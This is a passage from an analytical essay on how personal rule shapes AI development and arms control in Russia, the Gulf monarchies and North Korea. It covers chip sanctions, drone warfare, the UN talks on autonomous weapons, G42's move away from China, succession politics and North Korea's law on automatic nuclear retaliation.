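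In the same year the British company Tortoise Media ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries in its AI index, behind India and Brazil. Yandex said in 2025 that it had begun training its strongest model from the published weights of a Chinese one. That November Putin told an AI conference that Russia could not allow critical dependence on foreign language models. At the end of 2026 no Russian company has a general model that competes with the best American or Chinese ones.

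### Loyalty, sanctions or emigration

Loyalty appointments probably explain the least. Gref owes his career partly to Putin, but under him Sberbank built powerful computers and a working chatbot, far more than Saddam's son-in-law achieved with uranium. Tikhonova's institute is too small to have set the course of the whole industry. Patronage may still do harm by giving state money to the best-connected organisations and leaving less room for new companies, but that is hard to measure.

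Sanctions are a stronger explanation for Russia's lag in AI computing power. In November 2021 Yandex owned the world's 19th most powerful supercomputer, according to the TOP500 ranking. Three months later the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to Russia, and in March 2022 Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, stopped selling there. Russia had added no comparable machine to the ranking by 2025, although owners may now prefer not to report them. German Gref, the head of Sberbank, said in 2023 that AI chips were the hardest hardware to replace.

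Emigration also hurt Russia's AI development. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left the country and not come back. Arkady Volozh, who co-founded Yandex, condemned the invasion in 2023. The next year Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business and kept a few units abroad, where its engineers built Nebius, a company that rents out computing power for AI. In September 2025 Nebius signed a contract worth about $17 billion with Microsoft, so some engineers who might have built data centres in Russia now build them for an American firm.

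Russia was already well behind in AI before 2022, so sanctions and emigration can't explain the whole gap. Its economy is roughly a tenth the size of China's, its private investors have always been cautious, and successful owners have reason to fear that the state will take their companies. Since 2022 the loss of chips and people has probably mattered most. Both losses resulted from the invasion of Ukraine, so they are an indirect effect of personal rule. The war has damaged Russian AI much more than Putin's poor choices of people to run it.

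McNamara points out that authoritarian control also lets the government move resources from the rest of society into AI, especially for military use, which is roughly what has happened in the war.

### What the battlefield required

By most accounts Putin planned the invasion with a handful of security officials, and many ministers learned of it at the last moment. Three days before it began, he questioned his Security Council on television and corrected his foreign intelligence chief, who had stumbled over his answer. The plan assumed a short war, partly because the security services had provided misleading reports, as Nyrup described. The long war that followed created a need for small drones, which no Russian strategy had foreseen.

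The pilot of a small attack drone steers it by a video link, which jamming often breaks in the last few hundred metres. With automatic targeting, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and a small computer on the drone recognises the image and steers towards it after the signal has gone. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025, drawing on Ukrainian experience, that this could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Controlling the drone through a long, thin glass fibre is a simpler way to avoid jamming. Russian units did this on a large scale in 2024, before Ukrainian units did, without using any AI.

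A few weapons go further. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could find and select targets by itself using an Nvidia processor on a Chinese-made board. The chip bans evidently did not keep out the modest processors a drone needs, though they make it hard to buy the many thousands of much larger ones used to train a leading model. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) calls autonomous weapons a battlefield reality in this war. Reuters, in The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026), more cautiously described the weapons already used in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East as semi-autonomous. In most attacks a person still seems to choose the target.

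Ukraine did nearly all of this too, and some of it earlier. Its president, Volodymyr Zelensky, ordered a separate branch for unmanned systems in February 2024. Russia's defence minister announced a similar plan that December, and the new force was not in place until November 2025. Ukraine is an electoral democracy, although martial law has postponed its elections. Both countries faced the same jamming and shortage of infantry, and these battlefield conditions explain Russia's adoption of automatic targeting better than personal rule does. Putin did choose to start the war, and to keep fighting after the quick victory failed to come.

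Personal rule may have affected how well Russia adapted. Sergei Shoigu, a political ally of Putin with no career as a soldier, was defence minister for more than two years of the war. Putin replaced him in May 2024 with Andrei Belousov, an economist, and within months the ministry set up Rubikon, a well-funded centre that trains drone crews and develops their tactics. Belousov's appointment seems to have helped a good deal, much as Beria's did for the Soviet atomic bomb, but Putin made it only in the third year of the war.

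Lower-level commanders could still waste expertise. In September 2024, two experienced Russian drone operators died in an infantry assault. They had recorded a video saying that their commander had broken up their unit and sent them to storm positions as a punishment. The video caused an outcry among pro-war bloggers, and Belousov ordered an inquiry. This is only one case, and Ukrainian soldiers have made similar complaints about their own commanders.

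Ukraine also found a partial answer to false reporting. Its units earn points only for hits they can prove with video, and they spend those points on new drones. The system can tempt crews to chase easy points, but it gives leaders better data than the readiness reports that worry Chinese planners. A personalist ruler could copy it.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties act by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision.

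On 5 September 2026, a group of experts finished three years of UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the group's report significantly watered down, but noted record support for negotiating binding rules. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the International Committee of the Red Cross and several campaign groups were also calling for binding rules.

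The states met again in November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the supporters. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that favoured a binding agreement or were open to one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms.

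*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the negotiations failed, though Løvold clearly wanted a treaty. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, delegations had bracketed all the operative parts of the main proposal to mark disagreement, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". Supporters of a treaty then dropped that demand in favour of an "instrument" with some binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, they offered a text that left open whether the result would be binding at all. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases were gone by 3:30 a.m.

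The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. They will decide whether it is binding only after they draft it, so Russia and the United States can block a treaty again in 2028.

Delegates told one another that the head of the Russian delegation lacked instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. This looks more like a convenient way to refuse than a sign of personal rule, in which no official dares to concede anything without the ruler's word. Every diplomat needs instructions, and Moscow had known for months what the conference would have to decide.

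### Older nuclear promises

Russia's record on nuclear treaties is better evidence of what a ruler without constraints can do. In the 1990s the Duma, the lower house of parliament, could still refuse President Boris Yeltsin. It left START II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that he signed in 1993, unratified for seven years. Putin became acting president on the last day of 1999, and in April 2000 the Duma approved both START II and the treaty banning all nuclear tests. The December 1999 elections had also produced a friendlier Duma, so Putin was not the only reason for the change.

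In October 2023 Putin suggested that Russia might withdraw its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty, because the United States had never ratified it. The Duma agreed within two weeks, with no votes against, and Putin signed the law on 2 November. Like the United States and China, Russia remains a signatory, and it has not announced a nuclear test. Putin had approved the original ratification himself, so a country can reverse a commitment without a change of leader.

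New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let inspectors visit the other side's bases. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the Covid-19 pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation, and both houses of parliament approved this the next day. In September 2025 he offered to respect the limits for a year after the treaty ended, but the two governments had reached no agreement when the treaty expired in February 2026. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) notes that the expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without formal monitoring for the first time in decades.

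The United States had also dropped agreements. Trump left the ban on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and Putin cited American support for Ukraine as his reason for suspending New START. But Putin's decision was faster and more certain. He used a single speech to suspend a treaty that had taken months to negotiate, and nobody in Moscow with the power to object did so.

### Does personal rule predict refusal?

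Votes in the United Nations General Assembly are a crude test because resolutions don't bind anyone, but voting makes governments take a public position. The table uses the UN's published lists of states that voted against or abstained, and Spain's list of signatories from the A Coruña summit on military AI in February 2026. The 2023 vote took place in the Assembly's disarmament committee and the 2025 votes in the full Assembly. A dash means the state was on neither UN list, so it either voted in favour or did not vote.

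| State | Autonomous weapons, 2023 | Autonomous weapons, 2025 | Military AI, 2025 | A Coruña text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Not signed |
| Belarus | Against | Against | Abstained | Not signed |
| North Korea | Abstained | Against | Against | Not signed |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | – | Not signed |
| Saudi Arabia | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Not signed |
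| United States | – | Against | Against | Not signed |
| Israel | Abstained | Against | Against | Not signed |
| India | Against | – | – | Not signed |
| Türkiye | Abstained | Abstained | – | Signed |
| Ukraine | – | – | – | Signed |

The autonomous weapons resolution passed by 164 votes to 6 in December 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Burundi was the sixth country to vote against it. Russia, Belarus and North Korea are on Science Norway's list of personalist regimes, so half of the opponents fit the theory. But there are far more personalist regimes than countries that voted against the resolution. Azerbaijan, Tajikistan and Uganda, where one leader dominates, neither opposed it nor abstained. Most of these governments have little prospect of building advanced autonomous weapons, so they had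 nothing to lose from the resolution.

Military interests predict refusal better. The clearest example is a resolution on keeping human control over AI in nuclear command systems, which passed by 118 votes to 9. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, so a country could oppose the resolution and still support its aim. Russia has made no matching promise, and it inherited a Soviet system for passing on launch orders if the country's leaders were dead.

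Alliances can also influence how states vote. North Korea moved from abstaining to voting against after it signed a defence treaty with Russia in June 2024 and sent troops to fight for Russia, though its own weapons plans may be enough to explain the change.

A change of leader can also change a democracy's position. The United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024, under Biden, and opposed a similar one in 2025, under Trump. The American delegation said it feared global governance with central control over AI, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). In February 2026 Washington also voted against a UN scientific panel on AI. Russia and China voted for the panel, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026), and Ukraine abstained because the panel included a Russian,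 Andrei Neznamov, who works at Sberbank. Russia is evidently willing to join international discussions of AI that do not affect its weapons.

Russia's resistance to weapons rules extends beyond AI. In December 2025 it cast the only vote against a resolution supporting the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. Russia, China and the United States all stayed out of the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Wan and colleagues describe how supporters of that treaty left the consensus talks, set a two-year deadline and allowed decisions by vote, and 111 states eventually signed. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could take the same route without Russia's consent, though Russia would almost certainly not sign the result.

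### Who signed at A Coruña

The summit in A Coruña, Spain, was the third in a series on the responsible use of military AI. Its declaration listed 20 non-binding principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it on the day. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs now lists 45 supporters, including Britain, France, Japan, Pakistan, Morocco and Türkiye, but no Gulf monarchies.

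The United States signed at the two earlier summits, in 2023 and 2024, but declined this time. China supported the first text but neither later one. India and Israel attended the 2024 summit in Seoul but did not sign there either, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024).

Russia's absence doesn't show that it refused to take part. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* noted that, because of the invasion, the organisers did not invite Russia to Seoul. The war was still going on when the A Coruña summit met, so the hosts there may not have invited Russia either.

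Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Every government might prefer that all armies used AI carefully, but each fears that an enemy will ignore the rules and gain an advantage. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) suggests that the American and Chinese decisions made other countries more hesitant. Ukraine signed, although it has more reason than any other country to fear a less scrupulous enemy. The text was not binding, and Ukraine's government depends on the goodwill of the European states that supported the summit. Alliances, and how much a promise commits a country to, therefore seem to influence who signs more than war or personal rule does.

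### A promise that depends on Putin

Putin is 74, and his present term ends in 2030. If he died in office, the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, would become acting president, and an election would follow within three months. But Mishustin, a former tax official with no armed force of his own, might not actually hold power. Observers often mention younger men close to Putin, such as his former bodyguard Alexei Dyumin, but Putin has endorsed nobody. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran a private army, sent a column of troops towards Moscow, and many officials waited before taking sides. A succession could begin in the same way.

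Russia has had one orderly handover since the Soviet Union ended, when Yeltsin resigned in Putin's favour. Putin's first decree protected Yeltsin from prosecution. Putin could make a similar arrangement with a trusted heir, but he would face the crown prince problem from the day he named one.

The talks on autonomous weapons will run through 2027 and 2028, so Putin will probably still be in charge when they end. A successor whose views nobody knows would inherit any text he accepts. An heir from the security services would owe the post to people who gained from the war, and would take over drone factories and an unmanned force with its own commanders. That leader would find it harder to accept limits on automatic targeting than Putin would have in 2021. During a struggle for power, rivals could accuse a candidate who defended such limits of weakness, as Khrushchev accused Malenkov.

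A successor who needed to end the sanctions might be easier to deal with. Russia wants advanced chips that it can't make, so foreign governments would have something to offer in return for inspections or limits, as they did with Gaddafi. Gorbachev's example suggests that such a leader could change Russian policy within a few years. But the next leader could reverse it as quickly, since the Duma has shown that it will undo a ratification in two weeks. An agreement would protect other governments better if it included inspections that worked from the first day and let those governments withdraw in step with Russia.

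## The Gulf monarchies: family rule, named heirs and large bets on AI

Putin has endorsed no successor, but the ruler of Abu Dhabi named his heir in 2023, and Saudi Arabia also has a publicly known heir. Power is as concentrated in these two monarchies as in Russia, and both are spending heavily on AI. The main difference from Russia is that a ruling family supports the ruler, holds many of the top posts, and has removed rulers before. The Saudi royal family forced King Saud from the throne in 1964, and Abu Dhabi's ruling family replaced Sheikh Shakhbut with his brother Zayed in 1966.

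### Who decides

Mohamed bin Zayed is president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and ruler of Abu Dhabi, the richest of the country's seven emirates. He leaves much of AI policy to his brother Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser since 2016. Tahnoon also chairs G42, the country's main AI company, and MGX, a state-backed fund that invests in AI. In 2023 he took over the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, one of the world's largest sovereign funds. He can therefore judge whether a foreign supplier is a security risk, decide whether G42 buys from it, and finance the purchase.

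In Saudi Arabia the crown prince and prime minister, Mohammed bin Salman, runs the government for his father, King Salman, who is 90. Prince Mohammed chairs the Public Investment Fund, which has about $900 billion, and Humain, the AI company that the fund launched in May 2025. He is closer to a personalist ruler than Mohamed bin Zayed is, because few relatives can now overrule him. In 2017 the Saudi authorities detained hundreds of princes, ministers and businessmen in a Riyadh hotel and made many of them hand over assets. In 2020 they arrested Mohammed bin Nayef, the cousin he had replaced as heir.

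| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Main AI company | G42 | Humain |
| Its chairman | Tahnoon bin Zayed | Mohammed bin Salman |
| Largest plan | 5 gigawatts on one campus in Abu Dhabi | 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and over 6 by 2034, across the country |
| Position in late 2026 | First 0.2 gigawatts complete | About 0.47 gigawatts in early 2026, counting all companies |
| Access to top American chips | No licence for the government, or for G42 until April 2027 | Licence required |
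| Next in line | Khaled bin Mohamed, the ruler's son | Mohammed bin Salman, with nobody named after him |

Companies measure data centres by the electricity they use. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and by Nvidia's figures it can run 400,000 to 500,000 of its leading chips.

### Models, data centres and the Iran war

In 2023 a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon, a language model that matched some of Meta's and Google's by several measures. An essay published by Project Syndicate in 2024 credited authoritarian government for part of this success. It argued that officials could direct money to AI and let companies train models on data such as anonymised hospital records, with less fear of lawsuits. The argument has held up poorly for the UAE, whose models are well behind the best American and Chinese ones at the end of 2026. Computing power was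 scarcer than data, and the best chips came from American companies.

Both governments have since put most of their effort into data centres. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described the Abu Dhabi campus as the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42 leads the consortium, and one gigawatt is meant for a project with OpenAI. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported in December that the first 200 megawatts, 4 per cent of the planned total, were complete.

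Saudi Arabia started later and is now short of state money for its plans. Humain wants outside investors to put $2.5 billion into a data-centre fund, and its chief executive, Tareq Amin, hopes to list the company's shares by 2029. A banker quoted in Hancock's *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (2026) says the sovereign fund has told its companies to draw less on the state. In November Humain borrowed up to $667 million from a state infrastructure fund. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), the larger of two loans to Humain pays for power connections for up to 1 gigawatt, and the smaller buys chips for about 25 megawatts. The connections could therefore supply about forty times as much power as those chips need. Building them first makes sense if power takes longest to arrive, but much of the capacity in Humain's plans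 has no chips or customers yet. One exception is the 50 megawatts Humain has promised to an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, put these plans at risk without stopping them. In July, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centres in Bahrain after Iran said it had fired missiles at them. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an Arabic version of a Bloomberg report, found that work on the Abu Dhabi campus had continued and that MGX had raised $49 billion for AI deals that July. But some foreign investors preferred to wait. The projects also need customers, and a ruler cannot order foreign companies to sign up. Winston Ma, a professor at New York University who invests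 in AI, warned that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies the projects could become expensive buildings with no servers inside.

### How G42 changed sides

G42 built its early business with both Chinese and American partners. It used equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and owned shares in ByteDance, which owns TikTok. According to Middle East Eye, the Financial Times cited two unnamed sources in reporting that American intelligence learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles.

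In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, warned Tahnoon in person about G42's Chinese ties, according to The Decoder. The New York Times published the story that November. Within weeks G42 announced that it would stop using Chinese hardware suppliers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said, "We cannot work with both sides" (Fortune, 2023). In February 2024 he said that G42's investment arm had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. In April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, which agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud (Fortune, 2024).

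The CIA may have helped G42 address American concerns about its Chinese links. NDTV, drawing on a Wall Street Journal story, describes how an American officer, Jonny Gannon, became close to Tahnoon and Peng and quietly hinted at which links worried Washington so that G42 could deal with them. G42 later removed its Huawei equipment. The Jerusalem Post, drawing on the same story, writes that supporters of this approach feared that refusing the UAE chips would push it towards Beijing. G42 may have used the hints to resolve Washington's concerns or only to appear to. A report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee, who were building a case against the Trump administration, cites reporting that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm rather than giving them up. If the same family controlled that firm, the move would have changed little.

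In May 2025 the two governments signed a technology agreement and announced the campus. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, removed the need for licences for the UAE government, including its armed forces, and for G42 and its cloud company Core42. It also gave eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, similar rights in the country.

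The Commerce Department's approval of this access for G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027, and to keep it they must become American companies by then or apply again. Hancock reports that G42 has held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Tahnoon may therefore give up control of the country's AI champion to keep its access, three years after dropping its Chinese partners for the same reason. The war had helped the UAE's case, since the department cited the country's role in the campaign against Iran.

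### What speed and secrecy gained

Tahnoon did not need a parliament's approval to break with China. Britain decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks and gave its phone companies until the end of 2027. Britain's task was harder, because it had to change networks that millions of people used, while G42 was one company changing its own equipment. Still, a security official who also chairs the company can settle in one conversation what would otherwise take years of lobbying. Tahnoon could also make private promises to Washington that a public debate might have made embarrassing.

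The same arrangement had caused the problem, because Tahnoon was responsible for protecting the state from risky technology transfers and also chaired the company that critics accused of making them. Any Emirati official who spotted the danger would have had to report it to him. Most of the useful scrutiny came from American intelligence, newspapers and senators. This helped Tahnoon, since a foreign government was telling him things about G42 that his own staff might have kept from him. Saddam had no such outside source. But the American government was looking for threats to the United States, and nobody in Washington was checking whether the deals were good for Emiratis.

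Secrecy also led to a conflict of interest. In January 2025, days before Trump returned to office, investors backed by Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The public learned of the deal a year later. MGX separately used the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the July rule corrupt, though ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that nothing in the rule shows that these dealings influenced it. If they did, the policy could also end with Trump's presidency. The department issued the regulation allowing chip access without public comment, and a later administration could withdraw it the same way.

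### Two successions

Mohamed bin Zayed became ruler of Abu Dhabi in May 2022, after the death of his half-brother Khalifa. In March 2023 he made his eldest son, Khaled, crown prince, passing over several powerful brothers. He compensated them the same day by making Mansour a vice-president of the UAE and Tahnoon and Hazza deputy rulers of Abu Dhabi. The crown prince problem is milder here because a son in his forties can wait to succeed a father of 65, and the uncles have too much to lose to fight him.

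Tahnoon's AI companies are the most likely source of friction, because he controls them and Khaled will one day rule. In January 2026 Abu Dhabi already merged ADQ, a state holding company that Tahnoon had chaired, into a fund chaired by Khaled. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026), a story about four agreements OpenAI signed in Abu Dhabi in November, includes a photograph of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Khaled. Foreign companies seem to be getting to know the heir while his uncle still chairs G42. That would make an eventual handover easier for them, whether or not it goes smoothly inside the family.

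Saudi Arabia's succession is clear for only one reign. Since 1953 the throne has passed between sons of the kingdom's founder, and recent kings have taken it in old age. Mohammed bin Salman is 41 and could rule for decades. He has named no one to follow him, although the kingdom had a deputy crown prince until 2017. A change to the basic law that year bars a king of his generation from choosing a crown prince in his own branch of the family. This excludes his brother Khalid, the defence minister, and his own sons, unless he changes the rule by decree. If Mohammed died next year, the family would have to find a new leader after a decade in which he removed the obvious candidates. Humain would lose its chairman and main political protector.

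### Does a secure heir make a ruler more patient?

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that a ruler who expects to lose power soon takes what he can, while one who expects to stay has a reason to invest because he will collect the returns. By the same logic, a ruler with an heir has a reason to plan beyond his own death. For AI, that would mean spending more on projects that pay off in twenty years and caring more about preventing disasters he would not live to see.

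Historical research supports the first part of the argument better than the second. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell (2014) compared 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Fewer monarchs lost the crown by force where it passed to the eldest son than under other arrangements, such as election or succession by brothers. This suggests that Abu Dhabi's move from succession by brothers to succession by a son should make its politics safer. But the study measures whether monarchs kept power, not whether they spent money well.

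Timothy Besley and Marta Reynal-Querol (2017) classified national leaders from 1874 to 2004 by whether they came to power through their families. They found faster economic growth under hereditary leaders, but only where little else constrained the ruler. That fits Olson's argument, since a dynasty has a reason to protect its reputation even when no court or parliament constrains it. They also found that poor growth made hereditary rule more likely to end. Dynasties that last will therefore tend to be those that ruled in good times, which could make heirs look more useful than they are. National growth is also weak evidence of whether a ruler will fund a risky technology or a safety programme.

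The timing of events in the Gulf only weakly supports the claim. The UAE appointed a minister for AI in 2017, G42 started in 2018, and Abu Dhabi founded an AI university in 2019, all before Khaled became crown prince. Much larger investments came after his appointment, but they also followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when investors everywhere started spending more. Khaled's appointment could not have caused the original interest in AI, though it could have reassured partners planning a campus that will take years to build.

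Data centres are also a poor test of a ruler's patience, because chips go out of date in about five years and investors expect their money back within a decade or so, when Mohamed bin Zayed will probably still be alive. An heir should matter more for universities, basic research and safety work, whose benefits come later. In Saudi Arabia, the prospect of a forty-year reign did not make spending steady. The crown prince announced enormous building projects, then scaled several back when the money ran short, and his sovereign fund is now asking AI companies to find other investors. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus are under construction in Oxagon, which he had presented as a futuristic industrial city. This change of plans could be a sensible correction, or it could show what happens when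 a ruler thinks decades ahead and nobody can question the size of his first plan.

### Oil money, few citizens and American protection

Wealth is the most obvious rival explanation. The Gulf states have more than $5 trillion in sovereign funds, cheap energy and an urgent reason to earn money from something besides oil. Norway has saved its oil income for future generations under elected governments, so a state can plan for decades without a powerful heir. The UAE also has only about a million citizens among some eleven million residents. Such a country has reason to want machines that do the work of foreign staff or conscripts, whoever governs it.

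Kuwait is rich, small, family-ruled and under American protection, but it has built much less AI infrastructure than its neighbours. An elected parliament often held up large projects until the emir suspended it in May 2024, and the last two emirs took power in their eighties. Kuwait's case therefore supports the idea that weak constraints let rulers make large bets quickly, but the energy of younger rulers elsewhere in the Gulf could also explain the gap.

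American protection shapes the kind of AI these states pursue. The UAE can rely on American chips and companies because it already relies on American forces, and each new data centre gives Washington another reason to defend it. Mohammed Soliman of the consultancy McLarty Associates told Hancock that G42 and Humain want to stay inside the American AI system, and that outside capital helps them keep their access. North Korea or Russia could not choose to rely on American technology in this way. A ruler with no protector would have stronger reasons to build models at home, even if those models were poor.

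### Promises about safety

Both states readily join voluntary commitments on civilian AI. They signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which governments recognised the risks of the most advanced models, and backed a ministerial statement in Seoul the next year. G42 and the institute behind Falcon joined companies such as OpenAI and Google in promising to publish safety plans for their most capable models, and G42 published its plan in 2025. In July 2026 G42 joined an industry group on open and secure AI that Nvidia had started (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*).

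These promises require little of either country, because neither trains the models that would trigger the strictest measures. Membership helps both persuade American regulators and customers that they are safe partners. Toukan (2025), in *The Gulf’s AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism*, notes that their domestic rules are also mostly non-binding strategies and ethical guidelines, and expects Washington to put little pressure on them to go further. She worries that such guidelines will serve as cover for surveillance and the repression of critics. Surveillance helps keep these rulers in power, so they would lose a lot by limiting it. They have been more careful about commitments on weapons, and did not join the A Coruña declaration on military AI.

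Only the commitments attached to chips constrain the Gulf states. An American export control officer works in the UAE to check where sensitive goods go. The November 2026 limits on renting chips to Chinese customers, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, also cover foreign data centres. These limits are expensive for the UAE, which wants to sell computing to the world, but it could lose access to the chips if it refused to comply. Peng has described computing as a possible Emirati export. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit how much computing power a company could use to train one model, a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would be an obvious place to evade the limit. Washington could use its control over chips to make the UAE comply, as long as the UAE could not buy equally good Chinese chips.

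## North Korea's law on automatic retaliation, and whether AI could outlast a ruler

The Gulf monarchies depend on American protection and accept American conditions on their AI. Kim Jong Un, who has ruled North Korea since December 2011, relies mainly on nuclear weapons for his security, although he signed a defence treaty with Russia in 2024. If only he can order a nuclear strike, an enemy who kills him first might escape retaliation. His government tried to prevent this in 2022 with a law that requires nuclear retaliation even if he can't order it. As far as outsiders know, the arrangement doesn't use AI. But it is a rare public case of a personalist ruler planning for his orders to take effect after his death. Some researchers think AI could one day carry out a dead ruler's orders across a whole government.

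### What the law orders

North Korea's parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, adopted the law on 8 September 2022. Its third article gives Kim sole command of the nuclear forces, and an organisation whose members he appoints helps him decide on and carry out a launch. If an enemy attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. The law also allows North Korea to strike first if it thinks an attack on its leaders is imminent.

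South Korea has a published plan to strike North Korea's leadership in response to a nuclear attack, and it has rehearsed such operations with the United States. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, the law's clause on automatic retaliation is meant to deter such strikes by showing that killing the leaders would not disable the arsenal.

"Automatically" need not mean that a machine decides, and the law's wording fits each of the arrangements that analysts have described. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), from the North Korea-focused American website 38 North, interprets the clause as an order that Kim prepares beforehand for fixed targets and that surviving officials are not supposed to reconsider. Lee Sangkyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses thinks North Korea will try to build something like the Soviet Union's Perimeter system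 in the long term. In the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, Lee warns against taking the clause as permission for officers to decide for themselves. An analyst quoted in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* suggested that Kim may have chosen a senior official to authorise the strike.

### Why a ruler would want it

If an enemy killed Kim and his top generals in the first hour of a war, a surviving officer might hold fire, because launching a nuclear missile would invite the destruction of the country, while holding back might allow the officer to live and even negotiate. An enemy who expects the officer to hesitate will find killing Kim more attractive. If an order prepared in advance raises the enemy's estimate of the chance of retaliation from one in five to four in five, the enemy will think a nuclear reply four times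 as likely, though North Korea has no more warheads than before. Kim benefits from the order only while he is alive, because the threat discourages the attack.

A month before the law passed, 38 North's contributors had finished a study of how North Korea might arrange its nuclear command. The table summarises the options they considered.

| Arrangement | What happens if Kim cannot give orders | Main drawback for Kim |
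|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Units carry out an order he prepared | Little flexibility, and enemies have a strong reason to target him |
| Devolution | A named successor decides | The successor may become a rival, or may choose not to retaliate |
| Delegation | Officers carry out a launch he has already ordered, with some discretion | He may give the order too early or too late |
| Pre-delegation | Commanders may launch if they lose contact with him | A mistaken launch is more likely, and he no longer looks irreplaceable |
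| Hybrid | Some front-line units may act alone, while he keeps the long-range missiles | The risks of delegation, limited to a few elite units |

38 North concluded that North Korea's law came closest to an arrangement for automatic retaliation. Such an arrangement suits one-man rule because Kim does not have to name a successor or trust his generals, whom he has replaced much more often than his father and grandfather did.

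Democracies also fear a sudden attack on their leaders. Every new British prime minister writes a letter telling the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The United States has a long public line of successors to the president. So the danger of such an attack explains why nuclear states make these plans, whatever their form of government. Personal rule helps explain why Kim avoided naming a public line of successors, which would have brought him the crown prince problem.

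### The crew inside Perimeter

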